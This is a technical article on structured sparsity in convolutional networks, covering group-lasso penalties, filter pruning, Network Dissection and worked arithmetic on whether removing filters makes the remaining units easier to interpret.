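# Structured sparsity in convolutional networks and the interpretability of the filters it keeps

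## Filters, groups and interpretable units

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which compares many small patterns, called filters, with every part of its input. Trained networks often contain more filters than they need. One way to remove the surplus is to add a penalty to the training objective that pushes whole groups of weights to zero, so that engineers can delete the corresponding filters and run a smaller, faster network. The resulting pattern of zeros is called structured sparsity.

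Structured sparsity was meant to reduce computation, but a network with fewer filters also has fewer parts for a person to inspect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers began visualizing what convolutional filters had learned almost as soon as deep learning had its first practical successes. They found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. This raises the question of whether removing most of a network's filters also makes it easier to understand.

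### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a block of weights that covers a patch a few pixels wide and extends through all the channels. The layer slides the filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The resulting sums form a new grid, the filter's activation map, which shows how strongly each part of the image matches the pattern in the filter. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 maps, which are the next layer's input channels.

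Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels high and 11 wide, over 3 channels. The input is 227 pixels on a side and each filter moves 4 pixels at a time, so it fits in (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction and produces a 55 by 55 activation map.

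Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, write the weights of such a layer as a four-dimensional tensor with axes for filter, channel, height and width. Here the tensor measures 96 × 3 × 11 × 11. Fixing a position on the filter axis selects one filter, while fixing a position on the channel axis selects the slice of every filter that applies to one channel, such as red.

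| Part of the layer | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| One channel slice of one filter | 11 × 11 | 121 |
| One whole filter | 3 × 11 × 11 | 363 |
| One channel slice across all filters | 96 × 11 × 11 | 11,616 |
| The whole layer, without biases | 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 | 34,848 |

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one input channel for the next layer. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* that deleting a filter also removes its activation map, so the weights that the next layer's filters applied to that map can be deleted too. If the next layer has 256 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, deleting one first-layer AlexNet filter removes 363 weights from its own layer and 256 × 25 = 6,400 from the next. In a plain stack of layers, removing a quarter of one layer's filters cuts the computation by a quarter in both that layer and the next.

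Residual networks are harder to prune because their shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output, and the two stacks of maps must match. Li and colleagues therefore use the shortcut to choose which filters to remove from the block's last layer.

A unit is one filter together with its activation map, and it is what people try to interpret. A filter's weights are hard to interpret as a list of numbers, except in the first layer, where filters can be printed as small colour pictures. People can instead study which images, and which regions of them, produce high values in the activation map.

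### Two kinds of sparsity, and two times to create it

Sparsity means that many weights are zero. Setting three quarters of the weights in the same AlexNet layer to zero leaves 8,712 weights, but the number of filters left depends on where the zeros fall. If they are scattered over single weights, the sparsity is unstructured. All 96 filters remain, each with about 91 of its 363 weights, and the layer still produces 96 maps. If the zeros fill 72 whole filters, the sparsity is structured, and the layer keeps 24 filters with all their weights and produces 24 maps.

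Wen and colleagues measured an AlexNet with scattered zeros on graphics processors and found that the speedup was small, and sometimes negative, even in layers where more than 95% of the weights were zero, because the hardware handles irregular memory access badly. Removing whole filters avoids this problem because the remaining computation is smaller but still dense. The difference is more basic for interpretability, since only structured sparsity reliably reduces the number of units to explain. Scattered zeros usually leave the same number of units, each with fewer connections, though they can happen to empty a whole filter. Removing filters does not necessarily make the remaining ones simpler. Evidence about one kind of sparsity therefore should not be applied to the other without a further argument.

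The zeros can be created during training or afterwards. Wen and colleagues add a group penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so the network learns its task while the penalty shrinks some groups of weights to zero. Li and colleagues instead take a trained network, add up the absolute weights in each filter, delete the filters with the smallest totals, and then fine-tune the network, training it further to recover the lost accuracy. In *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a survey of more than 200 papers, He and Xiao (2023) classify the two approaches separately, as regularisation and filter ranking.

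The choice between a sparsity penalty and pruning matters less for interpretation in practice than in principle. In principle, a filter that survives a penalty can change while other filters shrink, whereas a filter that survives pruning learned its pattern in the full network and changed afterwards only through fine-tuning. But Wen and colleagues start from the weights of an already trained baseline, and Li and colleagues remark that zeroing filters during training has much the same effect as pruning and retraining in several rounds.

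### What it can mean to call a unit interpretable

Researchers use the word in at least three ways, and a unit can pass one test while failing another.

In one sense, a unit is interpretable if a person can predict what activates it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed crowd workers nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely do, then asked which of two new images activates it more. The unit's score is the share of right answers, and guessing gives 50%. Across 767 units from nine networks, scores averaged about 80% when the examples were natural photographs. However, the new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, and performance fell sharply when the researchers chose less extreme ones. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological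 Neural Systems* (2023) defends this kind of measure because nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for most everyday categories, which leaves human judgement as the standard.

A unit can also count as interpretable if it matches a concept from a list that people have labelled in advance. This test takes less human effort, because a computer can do the matching once the labels exist. Newer tools do not use a fixed list. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes a shift from manual inspection towards descriptions that vision-language models generate, and *LINE* (2026) automatically assigns text labels to the units of vision networks.

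In the strictest sense, a unit is interpretable only if it responds to a single feature. Many units respond to several, and these are called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by having features share units.

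A unit can match a concept label and still be polysemantic. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) lists a unit whose best single label is "person". The match is good enough to count under the usual rule, but the unit also responds to things other than people. When a study reports that pruning made units "more interpretable", readers need to check whether it measured the match to a label or the absence of polysemanticity.

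### Network Dissection

Most of the numbers in this field come from the concept-matching approach, particularly the procedure that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*. The procedure scores how well each unit marks a concept in images.

The images come from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

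1. Feed every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps. No further training takes place.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's label mask and keep the regions at or above the threshold. These are the regions the unit "marks".
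4. For each concept, count the pixels that lie in both the marked regions and the labelled regions, and divide by the pixels that lie in either. The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no labels of the concept's type. The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit is a concept detector.

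Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels in total, lamps occupy 8,000, and 1,500 pixels are in both. The union is 10,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 16,500, and the IoU is 1,500/16,500, or about 0.09, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. With an overlap of 600 pixels, the IoU would be 600/17,400, or about 0.034, and the unit would fail. The cut-off is lenient, since an overlap of just under 700 pixels is enough to pass, even though 93% of the pixels the unit marks are then not lamp. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changes how many detectors every network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable, so the counts are more reliable for comparing networks than for describing any single unit.

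A layer can be scored by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. If three units detect dogs, one detects grass and a fifth matches no concept, the layer has four concept detectors but two unique ones. Pruning can change this count, or the count per unit, without making any remaining unit more or less interpretable. Deleting two of the dog units leaves the count at two but raises the count per unit from 2/5 to 2/3, while deleting the grass unit instead lowers the count to one.

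Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human opinion, using an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its fifth convolutional layer, raters confirmed a human-written description for 194 of 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, which has 96 filters, the figures were 37% and 82%. The gap in the early layers arises largely because Broden has too few words for simple colours and textures. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the work, gives the example of a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and the procedure labelled "crosswalk". A unit that responds cleanly to something missing from Broden gets a low score.

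Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 maps of the fifth layer by a random rotation, so that each new map was a weighted blend of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's predictions need not change, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how many of their units match a concept. Compression papers routinely show that a pruned network keeps its accuracy, but this does not show that its units are still as interpretable as before, let alone more so.

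### Two questions

People who hope that structured sparsity will help with understanding tend to run two questions together.

One question is whether the units that survive become more interpretable. Answering it requires comparing a sparse network with a dense one of the same design, trained on the same data, using one of the measures above. If the sparse network scores higher, the method may have kept units that were already interpretable, or training may have made the surviving units more interpretable.

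The groups that the penalty selects may not correspond to recognisable features. A group is whatever set of weights the researcher decided to penalise together, such as a filter, a channel slice or a block of several filters. The penalty depends only on the size of the weights, not on what they detect, so a block of eight filters can survive because its weights are large and useful for the task, even if the filters detect unrelated things. Every surviving unit might also be easy to label even though the boundaries between groups don't match any difference in what the units detect.

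In early work on structured sparsity, Wen and colleagues and Li and colleagues judged their methods mainly by error rates and the amount of computation required, and did not set out to settle either question. Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, cited both papers for methods that induce structured sparsity (though Li and colleagues prune after training and add no penalty) and observed that "less is known" about how such regularisation affects interpretability.

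## What a group penalty does to the weights

A group penalty adds the lengths of groups of weights to the training loss. The length of a group w, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so the group (3, 4) has length 5. Wen and colleagues train a network by minimising

loss = data loss + λ · R(W) + λ_g · Σ ‖w_g‖

The data loss measures the network's errors on the training images. R(W) is an ordinary penalty on each individual weight, such as weight decay, which adds up the squared weights. The last sum covers every group in all the convolutional layers, and λ_g sets its strength.

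This last term comes from statistics. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied regressions in which one factor, such as a person's region, enters as several yes-or-no variables. A statistician usually wants to keep or drop the whole factor. Their group lasso, a form they credit to Bakin (1999), minimises

½‖Y − Σ X_j β_j‖² + λ · Σ √p_j · ‖β_j‖

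where Y holds the outcomes, X_j the p_j variables that encode factor j, and β_j their coefficients. With one variable per factor it reduces to the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm). Yuan and Lin also wanted the choice of factors not to depend on how somebody coded each factor's levels. The group penalty meets this requirement because it depends only on a group's length.

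The factor √p_j corrects for group size. The term ‖β_j‖ pulls every group towards zero with the same total strength, whereas the pull of the data grows with the number of coefficients, roughly as its square root when the pulls on individual coefficients are similar. Without the correction, large groups are harder to remove. Wen and colleagues omit it, while Bui, Park and colleagues (2019) include it in *ℓ0 Regularized Structured Sparsity Convolutional Neural Networks*. Filters in one layer all have the same size, so within a layer the factor changes only the overall strength of the penalty, but it also changes the penalty's relative strength across layers.

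### The shrinkage step

One way to train with such a penalty is to alternate two moves. An ordinary gradient step reduces the data loss, and a second step then shortens each group. The second step replaces a group w by the z that minimises

½‖z − w‖² + t‖z‖

where t is the learning rate times the penalty strength. Among all z of a given length r, the closest to w is the one that points in the same direction, so only r remains to be found. The expression becomes ½(r − ‖w‖)² + t·r, and setting its derivative to zero gives r = ‖w‖ − t. A length cannot be negative, so if ‖w‖ is at most t, the best choice is r = 0. The new group is therefore

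z = max(0, 1 − t/‖w‖) · w

Deleu and Bengio (2021) give this formula for networks in *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning*, where they use its general name, proximal operator. Yuan and Lin obtained the same shrinkage for regressions in which the variables within each factor are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and equally scaled.

The table below shows how the step changes three groups of two weights when t = 1. The last two columns show the same step with an ℓ1 penalty, which moves each weight towards zero by 1, and with weight decay of the form ½t‖z‖², which divides each weight by 1 + t.

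| Group before | Length | Group penalty | ℓ1 penalty | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.2) |
| (4, 0.2) | about 4.005 | about (3.00, 0.15) | (3, 0) | (2, 0.1) |

For the group (4, 0.2), the ℓ1 penalty sets the small weight to zero, but the group penalty multiplies both weights by about 0.75, and the small one stays non-zero because the other is large. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, state the general rule for regression that if a group is non-zero, all its coefficients are non-zero. A convolutional filter that a filter-wise penalty keeps is therefore dense, with a non-zero weight for every input channel at every position, though some of these weights may be small.

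Weight decay in this form never removes a weight, because its pull weakens as the weight gets smaller, and even the slightest benefit to the data loss keeps the weight away from zero. The pull of ‖w‖ does not weaken, because the function has a kink at zero, like the tip of a cone. *sparsegl* (2022), which presents software for fitting such penalties, attributes the removal of whole groups to this kink. Under Yuan and Lin's optimality conditions, a factor stays out of the regression when the length of the data's pull on its coefficients is at most the fixed threshold λ√p_j.

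### Why gradient descent needs a threshold

Standard training software has no separate shrinkage step. It computes the gradient of the whole loss, including the penalty, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient of ‖w‖ is w/‖w‖, which has length 1 however short the group is. Suppose the learning rate times the penalty strength is 0.001 and the gradient of the data loss is zero. A group of length 0.0003 then overshoots zero and lands 0.0007 away on the other side, and the next step returns it to where it started. The group can alternate between these two points indefinitely, whereas the shrinkage step would set it to zero at once.

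Researchers who use plain gradient descent therefore set small groups of weights to zero themselves. Deleu and Bengio point out that Wen and colleagues needed to do this after training. Bui and colleagues set a filter to zero when the normalised sum of its absolute weights is below 0.00001, because their optimiser left most weights small but non-zero. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, show that plain gradient descent can cause problems beyond these small leftover weights. In a simulated regression with 40 groups of variables, seven of them informative, plain gradient descent on the group lasso objective gave notably different results from a solver with a proper shrinkage step.

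The shrinkage formula above assumes one step size for the whole group, but popular optimisers such as Adam give each weight its own. Deleu and Bengio prove that the shrinkage step then has no closed-form solution in general, so they solve one equation numerically for each group.

Even researchers who apply the step often add a cut-off, since engineers usually want a network of a particular size. The number of filters left may then reflect a limit on computation as much as the result of training.

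### Choosing the groups

The formula applies to any set of weights, so the choice of groups determines which parts of the network the penalty can remove. Wen and colleagues tried several groupings. The table shows them for the first layer of AlexNet, which has 96 filters of 3 × 11 × 11 weights, and adds another grouping, blocks of eight filters.

| Group | Weights in each | Number of groups | Size factor √p | What a zero group removes |
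|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 363 | 96 | 19.1 | One output map |
| Channel | 11,616 | 3 | 107.8 | One input map |
| Filter shape | 96 | 363 | 9.8 | One position in one channel, for all filters |
| One channel slice of one filter | 121 | 288 | 11.0 | One filter's use of one channel |
| Layer | 34,848 | 1 | 186.7 | The whole layer |
| Block of eight filters | 2,904 | 12 | 53.9 | Eight output maps |

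Because removing a filter also makes one of the next layer's channels useless, Wen and colleagues penalise filters and channels at once:

λ_n · Σ ‖filter‖ + λ_c · Σ ‖channel‖

Every weight now belongs to one filter group and one channel group. Because these groups overlap, the simple shrinkage formula, which treats each group separately, no longer solves the problem exactly. If a filter's weights are zero but its bias is not, its feature map is constant rather than empty, and engineers can move the map's effect into the next layer's biases before they delete the filter.

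A shape group contains the weights at one position of one channel across all the filters. Removing such groups can make square filters irregular, but every filter in the layer gets the same outline. Channel slices are smaller still, and Wen and colleagues expected this to help the penalty quickly reach a high share of zero groups. Neither choice reduces the number of filters unless all the groups in a filter vanish. A layer group contains all the weights in a layer. Removing one would cut the path from image to prediction, so Wen and colleagues use layer groups only in residual networks, where a shortcut carries the maps past the missing layer.

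Blocks of several filters matter most when asking whether groups correspond to features. The length of a block is the square root of the sum of its filters' squared lengths, so the earlier arithmetic applies to the block as a whole. If a block contains one filter of length 4 and another of length 0.2, a step with t = 1 shrinks them to about 3.00 and 0.15. The weak filter stays because it shares a block with a strong one, whether or not the two detect similar things.

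### Variants of the penalty

The *sparse group lasso* removes single weights inside the groups it keeps. Friedman and colleagues write its penalty as

λ₁ · Σ ‖w_g‖ + λ₂ · Σ |w_i|

The sparse group lasso's shrinkage step first moves every weight towards zero by an amount set by λ₂, then shortens the group's weight vector by an amount set by λ₁. With both amounts at 0.5, (4, 0.2) becomes (3.5, 0) and then (3, 0). Friedman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data in which some groups had many relevant variables and others only one or two, and judged it an effective compromise between the lasso and the group lasso. Bui and colleagues replace the ℓ1 term with a count of the non-zero weights, because the ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the large weights that the network should keep. A count has no useful gradient, so they train a second copy of the weights alongside the first. At each step they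 set the copy's small entries to zero and pull the copy and the original closer together.

*Hierarchical penalties* nest one set of groups inside another. To remove whole filters and also, from the filters that remain, the channels they do not need, one can use

λ₁ · Σ ‖filter‖ + λ₂ · Σ ‖channel slice of a filter‖

When groups are nested, the shrinkage step remains exact if it shrinks the inner groups (the slices) before the outer group (the whole filter). The sparse group lasso is the special case in which the inner groups are single weights.

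*Non-convex penalties* deal with a side effect visible in the first row of the earlier table, where (3, 4) lost a fifth of its length although it was in no danger of removal. Deleu and Bengio study the group minimax concave penalty, which charges a group of length r

λr − r²/(2β) if r is at most βλ, and βλ²/2 otherwise.

The penalty stops rising at r = βλ, so it doesn't shrink groups whose norm is larger than that. With λ = 1 and β = 3, a full step still sets (0.3, 0.4) to zero but leaves (3, 4) unchanged. However, this penalty can have several local minima of its own, so the outcome may depend more on the initial weights.

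*Penalties on batch-normalisation scales* replace each group with a single number. Batch normalisation is a step that many networks insert after a convolution. It subtracts the mean of a filter's output over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Liu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, penalise only the scales:

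loss = data loss + λ · Σ |γ|

When a scale is near zero, the filter's map is nearly constant and the network can do without it. After training, Liu and colleagues rank the scales from all layers together, delete the filters with the lowest scales (70% of them, for example), and fine-tune. They need a cutoff because they too use plain gradient descent, which generally doesn't make scales exactly zero. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) adds a shrinkage step on the scales in every epoch, which can produce exact zeros.

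The last variant connects pruning with another way to compress a network. Decomposition replaces one large layer with a smaller layer followed by a cheap one that mixes its outputs. In *Group Sparsity* (2020), Li, Gu and colleagues place a square matrix A behind the filters. If X holds the image patches and the columns of W hold n filters, the layer computes

Z = X · (W · A)

with a group penalty on A rather than on W. Each column of A describes one output map as a mixture of the original filters. If a column vanishes, that output disappears, which amounts to pruning. Each row of A describes how one original filter contributes to all the outputs. If a row vanishes, nothing uses that filter any more, but all n outputs remain, which amounts to decomposition.

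A layer with 256 filters of 2,304 weights each has 589,824 weights in all. Keeping 64 columns leaves 64 filters and 147,456 weights. Keeping 64 rows also leaves 64 filters, but adds a mixing step of 64 × 256 = 16,384 weights that rebuilds 256 output maps. The row version suits the last layer of a residual block, whose outputs must match the shortcut, but anyone inspecting the result still has 256 output maps to explain. In the column version, the surviving filters are blends of the old ones, so there may be no original unit to compare them with.

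### Why a small norm need not mean an unimportant filter

All these methods assume that a group of weights with a small norm is dispensable. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) traces this assumption to regression, where it works only if all the variables have been put on a common scale. Measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its coefficient a thousand times larger but leaves the model otherwise unchanged. A network's inner layers can be rescaled in the same way because their units aren't fixed.

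Most convolutional networks pass each map through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a filter and its bias by a positive number a therefore multiplies the ReLU's output by a, and dividing the next layer's weights for that map by a restores the original predictions. For example, if the filter (3, 4) and its bias are multiplied by 0.1, and the next layer's weights for its map are multiplied by 10, the network still computes the same function. But the filter is now (0.3, 0.4), and the shrinkage step with t = 1 deletes it.

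Ye and colleagues illustrate this with a purely linear network that has an ℓ1 penalty on every second layer. Shrinking the penalised layers and enlarging the others brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making any weight zero. They add that gradient descent explores such rescalings very inefficiently. This makes the outcome less likely in practice, but the norms at the end of training may therefore partly reflect the initial weights.

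Batch normalisation makes the problem worse for penalties on filters. Doubling a filter doubles its output, along with the output's mean and standard deviation, so the normalisation cancels the doubling without any change elsewhere in the network (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The length of a filter therefore does not affect what the trained network computes, although it does affect how the filter responds to further training. Ye and colleagues conclude that many methods based on the group lasso, including that of Wen and colleagues, have a theoretical gap.

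Their remedy, like that of Liu and colleagues, is to penalise the scales γ. They argue that the sizes of these scales are comparable across layers because each scale multiplies a normalised quantity. This is an improvement, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because halving one filter's scale and shift and doubling the next layer's weights for its map still lowers a penalty on the scales alone without changing the predictions. Ye and colleagues use this rescaling deliberately to adjust how fast the scales shrink during training, and they concede that their method lacks a strong theoretical guarantee. Li, Gu and colleagues take a more practical approach and multiply each layer's penalty by its average group length, since typical group lengths differ widely between layers. This is meant to prevent a layer from shrinking to a bottleneck merely because its weights started small.

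Pruned networks often keep their accuracy, which suggests that a filter's norm has something to do with its importance. But a filter's survival is weaker evidence of its importance than the regression analogy implies, particularly when the penalty covers only one side of the connection.

### Weight decay is already a group penalty

If a penalty covers both sides, rescaling is no longer free, and the result is a link between weight decay and group sparsity. Let u be the incoming weights of a unit, including its bias, and v its outgoing weights, the ones that the next layer applies to its map. Weight decay charges the unit ½(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²). Multiplying u by a and dividing v by a leaves the function alone and changes the charge to

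½(a²‖u‖² + ‖v‖²/a²)

This is smallest when a² = ‖v‖/‖u‖. At that point both sides have the same length, and the charge is

‖u‖ · ‖v‖

For a unit with ‖u‖ = 4 and ‖v‖ = 1, the weight decay penalty is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Halving u and doubling v gives both a norm of 2 and lowers the penalty to 4, the product of the original norms. At any minimum of the full training loss, u and v must have equal norms, because otherwise rescaling them would lower the penalty without changing the data loss.

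The product contains no squares, so if we fix the length of the incoming weights u at 1 and let the outgoing weights v carry the scale, the sum over units is Σ ‖v‖, a group lasso on the outgoing weights. If two units have identical incoming weights of length 1, and outgoing weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), their total penalty is 2. A single unit with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights (1, 1) computes the same function with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Merging such duplicates never raises the penalty, and lowers it unless their outgoing weights point in the same direction. In this sense, ordinary weight decay already favours fewer units.

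Kolb and colleagues use the same algebra deliberately. Instead of relying on a unit's outgoing weights, they write each group as w = ω · γ₁ · … · γ_(D−1), where ω is a vector of the same size as w and the γs are extra numbers called gates. They then apply plain weight decay to all the factors:

(λ/D) · (‖ω‖² + γ₁² + … + γ²_(D−1))

At a minimum the factors balance, and the penalty equals λ‖w‖^(2/D). With D = 2 this is the group lasso. For w = (3, 4), the balanced factors each have squared length 5, and half their sum is 5, the length of w. With D = 3 or 4, which Kolb and colleagues recommend, the penalty is non-convex and leads to sparser solutions. They prove that the gated problem and the original one have the same local minima, so standard software can train with a group penalty without having to handle the kink at zero. After training, the gates are multiplied into the weights and are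 no longer needed. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge that how well the equivalence holds for gradient descent with large learning rates remains open.

The link has limits in real networks. In a network with one hidden layer, the total weight decay is exactly the sum of the products. In deeper networks, most weights are outgoing for one unit and incoming for another, so the balance still holds for each unit, but the total does not separate into one product per unit. A filter followed by batch normalisation can shrink without any compensation, and the scale and shift take over the role of u. Units whose maps are added to a shortcut cannot be rescaled on their own.

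A network can lose filters without an explicit group penalty. Wen and colleagues were surprised to find that four of the 32 first-layer filters in one of their baselines, a small network for the CIFAR-10 image collection, were entirely zero without any group penalty. They did not test whether weight decay was responsible. But most networks train with weight decay, so the "dense" network in a comparison has usually been under some pressure towards group sparsity too. A difference in interpretability between the dense and sparse networks would therefore measure the effect of increasing that pressure.

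## What theory predicts for the filters that remain

It is not obvious in principle whether removing filters should make a network easier to understand. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) set out three hypotheses about pruning in general. Pruning might improve interpretability, because surplus parameters obscure the simpler function the network learned. It might reduce interpretability, because a large network can represent many concepts in a detectable form, while a smaller one must compress them. Or it might make no real difference until enough parameters are removed to reduce accuracy.

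Their experiment supported the last hypothesis, but they removed individual weights and kept every unit. They thought removing whole filters might lead to quite different behaviour. Calculations with one or two filters can show the direction of a group penalty's effect in that case, but not the size of the effect in a trained network.

### Why the choice of axes matters

A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers for each position in an image. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A feature corresponds to a direction in this space, which may lie along one axis or between several.

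Bau and colleagues tested two explanations for why single units match concepts. Either most directions in the space match some concept, so the axes aren't special, or such directions are rare and training happens to line the axes up with them. When they randomly rotated AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, which supports the second explanation. With partial rotations, the count fell further the more they turned the axes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the later layers of the scene network, accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated features and 51.9% with the original ones.

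Anything in training that rotates the axes can therefore change how many units match a concept without changing accuracy. Batch normalisation considerably lowered the number of detectors, and Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because it lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. A group penalty could in principle rotate the axes in a helpful direction. However, the experiment shows only that the learned axes are better than random ones, so there may be little left to gain.

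### How a filter penalty depends on the axes

In a purely linear layer with two inputs and two filters, (3, 0) and (0, 1), each filter responds to one input. Rotating the pair of outputs by 45 degrees and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged. But the filters become (2.12, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71), and each responds to both inputs.

Weight decay is the same for both versions because the squared weights add up to 10 either way. The filter-wise group penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 for the original and 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47 for the rotated version, so the group penalty favours the version in which each filter uses a single input. This is the best theoretical argument that a group penalty could make units clearer.

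| Two filters | Sum of squares | Penalty on each filter | Penalty on both as one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 1) | 10 | 4 | 3.16 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 10 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| The same, rotated by 45° | 2 | 1.90 | 1.41 |

The argument does not apply when two features are equally strong, as in the second pair. The penalty is then 2 for every rotation, so it does nothing to separate them.

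For the third pair, suppose (1, 0) is a template for cat faces and (0.6, 0.8) a template for dog faces, which overlap because both animals have eyes and a muzzle. With one template per filter, the penalty is 2. After the rotation, one filter is proportional to the sum of the templates and the other to their difference, and the penalty falls to 1.90. The penalty therefore favours one filter for what cats and dogs share and another for what distinguishes them over separate cat and dog filters.

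Both results follow from the general rule that the sum of the filter lengths in a linear layer is at least the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its principal input directions. The two sums are equal exactly when the filters are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The penalty therefore favours orthogonal filters, which need not be meaningful.

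In a real network, a ReLU usually follows the filters. Once the ReLU has replaced negative values with zero, the next layer can no longer reverse a rotation of the filters. Most rotations therefore change what the network computes, and the data loss influences the choice of rotation far more than the penalty does. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating the layer's output instead of its filters.

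The ReLU also pushes features to line up with units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data whose true features they knew. With a ReLU on the hidden layer, many units came to represent a single feature, without any penalty on the weights. A group penalty would add to this pressure, perhaps only a little. In networks with batch normalisation, even the gap between 4 and 4.47 stops mattering, because a filter's length has no effect on the function.

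### Blocks of filters

The last column of the table is relevant to whether groups correspond to features. If both filters belong to one block, the penalty depends only on their combined length, which stays the same under any rotation within the block. A penalty on blocks of eight filters therefore does not encourage any of the eight to specialise.

The group penalty encourages features of similar strength to share a block. Suppose a linear layer has four orthogonal filters of lengths 3, 3, 1 and 1, arranged in two blocks. Putting the two strong filters together gives a penalty of √18 + √2, or about 5.66, while putting one strong and one weak filter in each block gives 2 × √10, or about 6.32. The first arrangement therefore has the lower penalty, and its weak block is also easier to remove. This is true even if one strong filter detects dogs and the other detects windows. Group boundaries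 would follow meaning only if related features happened to be similarly strong, or if something else in the training pushed them together.

### Why the penalty also rewards sharing

The argument that structured sparsity harms interpretability starts from the same arithmetic. Two orthogonal templates of length 1 incur a penalty of 2 if each has its own filter. A single filter that contains both has length √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. For 16 templates, the penalties are 16 and 4. Unlike a rotation, merging changes the function, because the merged filter outputs one number instead of two. The network loses accuracy if it needs to tell the templates apart, but this arithmetic doesn't show how much.

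A network that uses one filter for two features can lose little information if the features are rare, which is the idea behind superposition. Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the filter is the first feature's template minus the second's. Its output is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. Two later ReLUs can recover the features, one from the positive values and one from the negative. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in 5% of images, both appear in 0.25% of images (0.05 × 0.05).

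In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare this sharing with storing one feature and ignoring the other. Ignoring a feature gives a wrong answer in 5% of images. Sharing gives two wrong answers in 0.25% of images, a tenth as many errors. They also show that the nonlinear readout is essential, because a linear one recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

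A group penalty favors sharing even more. Suppose each wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, the templates still have length 1, and the penalty strength is λ_g. The expected loss is then 2λ_g with two separate filters, 1.41λ_g + 0.005 with a shared filter, and 0.1 with both features dropped. The shared filter gives the lowest loss when λ_g is between about 0.009 and 0.067. Below that range, keeping two filters is best, and above it, dropping both features is best. Dropping just one is never best. If the features appear in 20% of images, the range for sharing becomes 0.137 to 0.226, and if they appear in more than about 29%, sharing is never best. So a moderate penalty should merge rare features first, while a very strong one would leave fewer features rather than more mixed ones.

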